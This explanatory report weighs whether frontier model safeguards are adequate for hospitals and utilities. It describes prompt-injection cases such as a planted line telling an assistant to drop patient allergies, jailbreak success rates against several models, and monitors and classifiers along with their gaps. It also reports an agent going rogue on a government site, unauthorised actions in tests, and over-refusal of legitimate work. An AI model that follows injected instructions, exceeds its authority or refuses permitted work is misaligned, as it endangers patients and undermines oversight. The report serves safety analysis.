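# Are the safeguards on frontier language models good enough for health care, critical infrastructure and other high-sensitivity uses?

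## Safeguards, robustness and what counts as a high-sensitivity use

Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. They answer questions and write text and code. Models that can also use other software to search records, send messages or run commands are called agents. *What Should Health Care Do About AI's Lack of Guardrails?* (2026), from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, describes such systems being used in hospital billing and scheduling, and increasingly in decisions about patients.

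The best-defended frontier language models are now much harder to trick into harmful behaviour than the models of 2024 were, but their safeguards may still not be good enough for work in which one failure could injure a patient, cut off a town's water or help somebody build a weapon. People who disagree about this often have different dangers in mind and define "good enough" differently.

### Safeguards and the attacks on them

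A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Refusal training, for instance, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate program that checks the model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and flags or blocks whatever looks harmful. Developers now tend to use several safeguards together, an approach called layered safeguards or defence in depth. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, this approach is meant to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails.

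A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a bookshop forbids its chat assistant to give away the endings of novels. A customer who hits on a wording that makes the assistant name the murderer has found a jailbreak. If the same wording works for nearly every crime novel in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe rather than a one-off toxic remark. Universal jailbreaks are the bigger worry because a seriously harmful project takes many exchanges with the model.

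Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently, so counts from different studies are not directly comparable. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests from the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also considers the quality of the answers. The universal jailbreaks its testers found drew out forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give.

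In a different attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or a patient record, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it for interview, and the applicant gets the interview. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may not notice anything odd. The attack works because a language model predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, and nothing inherent to the model separates the recruiter's instructions from the applicant's data. Database software can keep the two apart, which is how programmers fixed SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar. David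 C thinks there may never be such a fix for prompt injection.

Robustness is how well safeguards hold when someone is trying to defeat them. It differs from reliability, which is how often the model gets things right when nobody is attacking, and a model can have much more of one than the other. Robustness also trades off against usefulness. A model that refused every question about poisons would be hard to misuse, but it couldn't help a doctor treating an overdose. That would be a false refusal (the blocking or declining of a legitimate request). False refusals are a risk in hospitals because staff ask many questions that look alarming out of context.

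### Three routes to harm

An outsider can use a model to attack a hospital or utility, or manipulate a model that the organisation uses. The organisation's model can also err or exceed its authority without any attacker. These three risks are close to the categories that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drew up for critical infrastructure in December 2023: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in design and implementation. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reproduces CISA's categories.

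An extortion gang might misuse a model by asking it for help breaking into a hospital's network. Refusal training and classifiers are meant to prevent the model from helping. If they work, the gang either gives up or tries another model, since, as Timm and colleagues point out, attackers can shop around for one with weaker safeguards. The hospital has no control over these safeguards, which belong to a company whose customer in this case is the gang.

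Now suppose the hospital has an assistant that summarises referral letters, and someone has planted a line in one letter telling it to leave out the patient's allergies. This is manipulation, but a classifier that looks for weapons recipes or intrusion code is unlikely to stop it, because the letter and the summary both look like ordinary medical text. Finally, if nobody has planted anything and the assistant simply gets a dose wrong, there is no harmful request to refuse. Such errors are not rare in tests. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a Mount Sinai-led experiment in which 20 models responding to prepared clinical instructions made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time, and 10.1% with a brief safety reminder.

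A water utility runs its pumps, valves and chemical dosing with operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), from the water sector's security body, WaterISAC, warns that attackers increasingly target these systems. An attacker who used a language model to find a way in would be misusing it. An attacker could also manipulate the utility's own assistant by hiding an instruction in a supplier's manual (prompt injection), leading the assistant to recommend the wrong valve setting. Even without an attacker, the assistant might produce a plausible but false chlorine reading, and an operator might act on it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, lists both prompt injection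 and fabricated data among the risks. Because language models can fabricate data, it says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

A safeguard within a deployment can also miss threats from outside it. A rule that an operator must approve every valve movement guards against a false reading and perhaps a planted instruction, but not against an intruder who used a model elsewhere and now has the controls. The claim that safeguards work is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what they work against. The UK AI Security Institute found the clearest progress in safeguards against biological misuse, but a hospital can learn very little from that about its letter-summarising assistant.

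Agents have expanded the ways a model can cause harm without an attacker. KFF describes how an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that held health data, and treats it as a case of an agent going rogue. For the website, the harm came from outside, as it does in misuse, but the cause was a model exceeding its authority. An organisation can therefore be harmed this way even if it doesn't run the model itself.

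No single party controls all of these risks. The developer can do most about misuse, while manipulation and error depend heavily on what the hospital connects the model to and who checks its work. The American Medical Association has partly divided the responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that it assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations.

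### What makes a use high-sensitivity

A high-sensitivity use is one in which a single failure can cause death, serious injury, loss of an essential service or mass harm. This definition uses severity alone because severity is easier to judge in advance than probability, which is disputed. The level of a risk normally combines the magnitude of the harm with its probability, and GAO uses the term that way, but federal agencies have struggled to estimate probability. GAO reviewed 17 AI risk assessments that agencies had written for critical infrastructure, and none measured both magnitude and probability.

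It matters whether anyone can undo a severe failure. A billing office can correct a wrong bill, but nobody can take back a wrong injection or weapon instructions that someone has already read. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health systems now design an AI tool's off switch before they launch the tool. CISA wants every AI-enabled process in a plant to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. These precautions are sensible, but an off switch only prevents further errors and doesn't undo earlier ones. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment manually.

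The remaining factor is the chance that a person catches the error in time. If an assistant writes *N* summaries a year, each with a probability *p* of containing a dangerous mistake, and a clinician catches a share *c* of those mistakes, about *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) get through. As an illustration, suppose there are 100,000 summaries a year and one in every 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, which makes ten mistakes a year. If the clinician catches nine in ten, one gets through. With the same model, five get through if the clinician is tired, or has come to trust the tool, and catches only half.

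*c* can fall close to zero when problems develop quickly. CISA urges caution where an AI system directly influences control of a plant, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The formula does not apply to misuse, because the only person reading the output is the one who wants the harm.

High sensitivity therefore depends more on the use than on the sector. In a hospital, advising on drug doses is far more sensitive than drafting a staff rota. According to CISA, utilities typically use language models on their business networks, away from equipment such as pumps. Much of that work is not high-sensitivity, but it can become so if an office assistant has a permanent connection into the control network. This is one reason CISA prefers designs that send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network. A public chatbot with no connection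 to any hospital or utility can also be a high-sensitivity use if it could provide information that would help someone cause mass casualties.

### Four meanings of "suffice"

Two people who have the same use and the same danger in mind can still mean different things when they say the safeguards are good enough.

In the least demanding sense, safeguards are good enough if they are better than the last model's. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, and more than seven hours to develop a new one for the later system, roughly a fortyfold increase in effort. That is real progress, but the expert bypassed the safeguards both times, and the comparison doesn't show how much more they need to improve.

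"Good enough" may also mean that the safeguards meet a minimum shared by the industry. FAR.AI proposed such a minimum in July 2026, consisting entirely of defences that developers already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls it "a shared floor". To meet it, a model must withstand common, readily available jailbreaks for mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that meeting it "does not guarantee a secure model". It leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, other domains of harm, and every failure that is not misuse, so it covers neither the planted line in the referral letter nor the wrong dose. Failing to meet the floor is more informative than meeting it, because it shows that the developer has not put in place protections that its competitors have.

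A developer that calls its safeguards good enough is more likely to mean that the remaining risk is below its own threshold. Several companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out testing plans, capability thresholds and access controls, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Roughly, once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have safeguards strong enough to reduce the remaining risk to a level it accepts. A threshold of this kind at least concerns risk, unlike a comparison with last year's model or a competitor's. Models have already started to cross their developers' own high-risk thresholds, as Timm and colleagues note. However, the frameworks vary in scope and rigour because there is no shared standard, and the company that sets the threshold also wants to release the model.

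For most uses in a hospital or a plant, the most demanding meaning of "good enough" is that the model is as safe as the sector requires its other equipment to be. A hospital buying an infusion pump wants to know how and how often it fails and what happens to the patient when it does, not just whether it is better than last year's pump. The sources are discouraging on this standard. CISA says that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that international technical standards for AI are mostly written with office IT in mind. In medicine, UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports that even advanced models fall short on key measures of safety and trustworthiness. The word "safety" also causes confusion, because CISA's guidance always uses it to mean functional safety (keeping physical systems from harming people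 or property), whereas AI developers often use it for a model's refusal to help with something dangerous.

Much of the disagreement over whether safeguards suffice comes from people using the same words to mean different things. A developer who points to the fortyfold gain and an engineer who refuses to let a language model control a valve may both be right. Agreeing on definitions would not settle everything, because people also dispute the facts, above all how rare failures are and whether any test could show this.

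There are three main positions. The first is that layered safeguards are now sufficient, because a harmful failure has to get past all of them at once. The second is that they are insufficient, because determined attackers still get through and nobody has shown that failures are rare enough for what is at stake. The third is that any model will sometimes fail, so the answer depends on how well the surrounding system limits the damage. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool where that system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

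## The case that layered safeguards are now sufficient

The companies that build frontier models make this case for particular models rather than for AI in general. The clearest version is OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI believes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, a level above High. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage, so its case depends on the safeguards.

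The phrase "sufficiently minimize" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Under these rules, OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the Critical level it must also have safeguards during development. "Good enough" here means that the risk is below the developer's own threshold. For Astra, the claim covers malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but not errors such as a clinical assistant getting a dose wrong.

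### One request through the layers

Suppose somebody asks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a working attack on the software that runs a water utility's pumps. This is close to one of the three cyber catastrophes that OpenAI plans for in the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Other developers use much the same kinds of defence as OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists training of the model's behaviour, detection and intervention, and access control among current practices.

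The first layer is refusal training. OpenAI trained Astra to decline such requests, including when they come as jailbreaks, and used simulated agent tasks to teach it to act safely as well as answer safely. A plain request for the attack should fail here. This layer needs no second program, but the model has to judge intent largely from the text it is given, so it sometimes refuses legitimate questions. OpenAI can also apply a stricter boundary to accounts that look risky, so that Astra declines most dual-use work (work that can serve both protection and harm) as well.

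If a jailbreak gets past the training, classifiers check the conversation. A fast one only determines whether the subject is cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. Anything it flags goes to a slower model, which classifies the response using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The fast one runs first because running the slower model on every conversation would be expensive.

Other classifiers monitor a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes to produce each word. Some patterns in these numbers tend to precede harmful content. When OpenAI's system detects such a pattern, it pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then resumes or stops the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that this approach helps because an attacker who can craft inputs that distort a model's output has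 a much harder time manipulating its internal states. These classifiers add little computation because they use activations the model has already produced. However, developers must train and tune them separately for each model, since the patterns differ.

Another monitor reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. This layer is mainly for a different danger, an agent that goes beyond its instructions. If the utility had asked Astra to test its billing software and the agent had started exploring the pump controls, this monitor should detect that and could pause the task. Because it runs while the agent is working, some harm may happen before it intervenes. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to one of its programming interfaces, and on another the monitor can't automatically pause certain requests, so a utility that builds its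 own assistant needs to know which interface it is using. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power needed for this monitoring as significant.

An attacker might divide the work into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several conversations or accounts. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk across whole operations, and its monitors use more context for users it considers high-risk. This depends on linking activity to a person. Companies that offer Astra to their own customers can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the rest.

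Attackers who keep trying can also lose their accounts. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and it may restrict, suspend or ban them. It calls this a coarse tool, because people who defend computer systems can look a lot like people who attack them.

The last layer limits who can use the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI reserves them for verified users through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In its tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that attackers could use a flaw, while Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some limits remain even for verified users, for whom Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. The programme creates delay and paperwork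 for defenders, and it makes trusted accounts worth stealing. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security.

Anthropic divides access in a similar way but gives the two versions different names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

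### Missed attacks and false refusals

A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer sets the threshold score at which blocking begins. Any threshold produces errors, because some harmful and harmless requests get similar scores. Lowering it catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. At one setting, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 requests. At a stricter setting, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 1%, or about 10,000. The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, most of the blocked requests are harmless at either setting.

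Only a better classifier can reduce both missed attacks and refusals of harmless requests, and Anthropic's strongest evidence is that it has built one. Its constitutional classifiers learn from artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) but refused too many harmless requests. The next version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. It increased refusals of harmless queries by only 0.38%, but it needed 23.7% more computing power, and participants in a public bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that refusals and computing demands limited how widely that system could be deployed.

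The newer system came from three changes. Anthropic first replaced separate checks of the question and the answer with one classifier that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless without its question. That cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but required 50% more computation. Anthropic then added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The smaller classifier can be set to flag too much, because flagging an exchange only sends it for a second check. Finally, Anthropic made the first stage a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and combined its score with the larger classifier's to make the final decision.

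According to United Nations University, the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges, so around 55,000 in a million are examined more closely. The system refuses about 0.05% of harmless queries, or roughly 500 in a million, compared with 3,800 in a million for the previous version. It requires about 1% more computation.

The gain in efficiency does not seem to have reduced robustness. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew out answers to all eight test questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would give.

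The 0.05% is also an average over everything people ask Claude, including recipes and computer code. False refusals probably cluster among people whose work resembles misuse, so a toxicology department could have a far higher rate than the average user. A hospital therefore can't learn much from the average about whether its specialists could rely on the model.

### How developers set the threshold in practice

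Developers have recently released their most capable models with strict settings and then loosened those settings. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI accepted that this would hinder harmless users, and it let them retry their prompts on less capable models.

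Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, tuning Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead. This is a milder failure than a refusal because the user still gets a reply. IT Brief New Zealand describes a wider "safety margin" in which the classifiers could block a request that might well be harmless if they couldn't establish clearly enough that it was safe.

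*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Fable 5 still would not do dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, states that the cybersecurity safeguards target the same risky dual-use exchanges as before, but Anthropic now allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A hospital or utility that builds on one of these models should expect the safeguards to change again, possibly becoming stricter.

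OpenAI's biology figures for Astra show the trade-off between safer responses and needless refusals. On its tests of refusal training, the share of safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra, but refusals of harmless requests doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio saw the same pattern with the safeguards on: Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%, and 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. OpenAI says that Astra answers more safely overall while making fewer needless refusals. That may be true across all subjects, but needless refusals rose in biology, which matters more to a hospital than the overall average.

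### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The best-known number in OpenAI's case is that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was static, meaning the attacks were fixed in advance. Attacker models, including OpenAI's automated red-teaming system GPT-Red, wrote the prompts. OpenAI turned off the classifiers and other production safeguards for the test, so the results measure refusal training, not the full set of safeguards.

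| Type of harmful request | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement is real, but the comparison probably overstates it. OpenAI points out that the attacker models designed these prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models would be expected to score low. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra's lowest score is in cybersecurity, the only area where OpenAI rates it Critical. About one in twelve of those attacks got past refusal training, which leaves many for the other layers to stop.

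OpenAI also ran an adaptive test, in which attackers see the model's replies and try again. Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help on every attempt an attacker makes. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would resist 50 independent attempts in a row only about 60% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

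Other tests covered the model together with its safeguards. In regression tests, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from previous testing periods and found no material weakening. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, and one part of that search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip for the tested model alone. The search found new ways to get help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms then looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help while leaving the model able to do the work. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria, although they could see more of the safeguards' decisions than an ordinary user can.

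Prompt injection results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests, which covered coding, computer use and other software tools. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's test is more informative for a hospital whose assistant reads incoming letters, because an attacker can send more than one. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, when it came out, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark.

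OpenAI tested how often models take unauthorised actions in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unapproved payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI added its standard rules on when to ask the user first, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so 3% is not an estimate of how often Astra goes wrong in ordinary work.

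Later models have not consistently followed this trend. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it disclosed that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined in testing and that it had adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly mitigated. Both models are also rated Critical for cybersecurity. Strong results for one model are therefore not good evidence about its successor, and a developer has to show with each release that its safeguards are sufficient.

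### Slow, costly and visible

None of these companies claims that its safeguards are unbreakable. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. SC Media reports that Anthropic judged Fable 5's cyber safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls soon afterwards, and that Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

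Developers argue that safeguards don't need to stop every attempt if they make a harmful project slow, expensive and easy to notice. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer in biology because it thinks someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, each of which is another chance to catch them. If monitoring has a 20% chance of noticing any one harmful exchange, and the chances are independent, someone who needs 20 exchanges has only about a 1% chance of going unnoticed. Different safeguards may still fail together, though OpenAI says it trained the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make this less likely.

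Jailbreaks may also make the model less useful to the attacker. Anthropic found that some reduced a model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. But the loss varied a lot between jailbreaks, which concerns Anthropic because attackers could probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

Detection is useful only if someone responds. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks, and it is working with other companies on a common way to rate them. Anthropic has proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, that takes into account how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and how wide a range of tasks it works on. A shared scale would help response teams distinguish jailbreaks that produce dangerous answers from those that produce merely embarrassing ones.

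This argument is more convincing for biological weapons than for some other dangers, because a weapons project may take months and leave many traces. An attacker can copy a working exploit and use it after losing the account that produced it. An instruction planted in a referral letter has to work only once to remove a patient's allergies from a summary. In both cases the developer may notice the attack too late to prevent the harm.

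### The cost of holding models back

Developers also argue that waiting for perfect safeguards would do harm. Anthropic says that its Mythos models have helped defenders secure critical software and sped up work on new treatments. OpenAI hopes that giving vetted biologists access will advance diagnostics and preparation for epidemics. If a model can find a flaw in hospital software before a criminal does, withholding the model from the hospital's defenders leaves patients exposed, and patients can die when a useful treatment is delayed. The developers don't estimate how many lives could be saved or attacks prevented, so nobody can yet weigh these benefits against the risk of misuse.

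Tiered access is meant to keep most of the benefit with less of the risk, but it only partly succeeds, at least at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI initially planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their vulnerabilities. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that, without appropriate safeguards, the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

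Two of OpenAI's admissions weaken its case. The company reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which makes the layer that monitors it less dependable. It also expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. They may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some that appear unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue. In software that an organisation has connected to Astra through the programming interface, the task stops instead, so a hospital or utility that uses Astra this way needs another means of finishing it.

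## The case that they are not sufficient

Developers concede that somebody could probably break any safeguard with enough time and effort. Critics think this concession is fatal to the developers' case wherever one failure could kill patients or cut off an essential service. Their argument has five premises:

1. Testers keep finding ways through even well-defended systems.
2. In high-sensitivity uses, the worst successful attack matters, not the average.
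3. An attacker can try again, and can move to the weakest model that is capable enough.
4. A jailbroken model stays capable.
5. The harm that a breach allows grows with the model's capability.

If all five are true, a determined attacker will eventually have a very capable model to use, however good the best safeguards are. This is mainly an argument about misuse. Parts of it also apply to prompt injection, but none apply to an assistant that gets a dose wrong with no attacker involved.

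### Who holds it, and how far

The researchers who supply the evidence mostly stop short of concluding that safeguards are insufficient for high-sensitivity uses. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safeguards are improving but that attackers can still get around them, especially on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports their conclusion that layered safeguards will be necessary, together with measures that make society more resilient, such as better detection tools and stronger institutions. So they don't think safeguards are enough for society as a whole, but their conclusion doesn't address any particular hospital or power company.

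The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of the testing. Davies, who works there, thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers, but he says the progress so far is real. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that no current approach guarantees the safety of open-weight models, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

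FAR.AI considers many current safeguards insufficient, mainly because protection is uneven across frontier models. It argues that the security of the whole field depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that an attacker can reach. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also says that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". It describes every weakness FAR.AI's testers found as fixable, because other developers already use defences against each one.

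Some of the most useful evidence comes from Anthropic, which also argues the opposite case for its own models.

### Testers keep getting through

At the time of his talk, Davies and his team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers and had jailbroken every one they tried. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse than earlier OpenAI models, but that FAR.AI's testers still bypassed all its real-time safeguards in 2025. OpenAI dealt with the vulnerability before release. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts.

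These results are about a year old, and the best models have improved since. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested in July 2026, and the private firms that OpenAI hired found none for GPT-6 Astra that met the company's criteria. The past record therefore supports the premise well, but it is less certain that the premise will hold in future. Failed searches don't show that a model has no universal jailbreak, though past successes don't guarantee that attackers will find one. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, because that happened over the two years he describes.

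Davies's explanation of the progress matters more to a hospital than the record of breaches. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack, although some researchers had hoped that smarter models would recognise attempts to trick them. The large gains came from companies investing in particular defences against a narrow set of dangers. Davies gives the example of a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. An organisation worried about something outside the developer's priorities may be getting the weaker protection.

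### Averages and worst cases

An attack success rate is an average over attempts, but attackers don't choose their attempts at random. Suppose testers try 1,000 different attacks and ten succeed, a success rate of 1%. If one of those ten is a universal jailbreak and somebody posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed most of the time, so the 1% figure is almost useless for estimating the danger from those people.

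A buyer who sees only how often a model complies with direct harmful requests can wrongly think it very safe. FAR.AI found an extreme case in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when a single reusable attack was used.

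Averages are still the right measure for accidental failures. If an assistant occasionally gets a dose wrong, the hospital needs to know how often, and the worst example in a test won't help it estimate that. Prompt injection falls in between, because the attacker picks the wording that works best but the damage is usually limited to what one organisation's assistant can reach. The premise is strongest for weapons and cyberattacks, where one person's success can harm thousands of people and others can repeat it.

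### The weakest capable model

The simpler half of the third premise is that users can retry a request the model has refused. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. A company that runs its own model can at least suspend users who keep trying.

Suspension is less effective if the attacker can switch to another model. FAR.AI describes a race in which an attacker who meets a refusal keeps trying other models until giving up, attracting attention or finding one they can break. Leading developers can make their own models very difficult to misuse, but they can't stop an attacker from trying someone else's.

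FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed that the model's safeguards were easy to bypass (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But three attacks that needed no advanced knowledge of machine learning succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain.

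| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's time | Success across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Existing public jailbreak | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Second attack | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Third attack | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The 15-minute attack is the most worrying of the three. Somebody had made it for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked on the new model unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues ran the test through DeepSeek's online service, so an attacker would not have needed a computer powerful enough to run the model.

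Other open-weight models have done little better. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that simple methods bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI found much the same with the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

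### Why open weights are different

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run a copy on their own machines. Most of the safeguards on a model like GPT-6 Astra are not in the weights. Someone running a private copy can leave out the classifiers, and the company can't monitor or ban them. Refusal training is in the weights, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

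When testers broke GPT-5's safeguards, OpenAI fixed the problem for everybody. DeepSeek could add protections to its online service, but it cannot patch or recall the copies of its models that people have already downloaded.

Open weights let organisations such as hospitals run a model without sending patient data to an outside company, adapt it to specific tasks, and rely on it not to change unexpectedly. The same features mean that no one outside the organisation can control the model.

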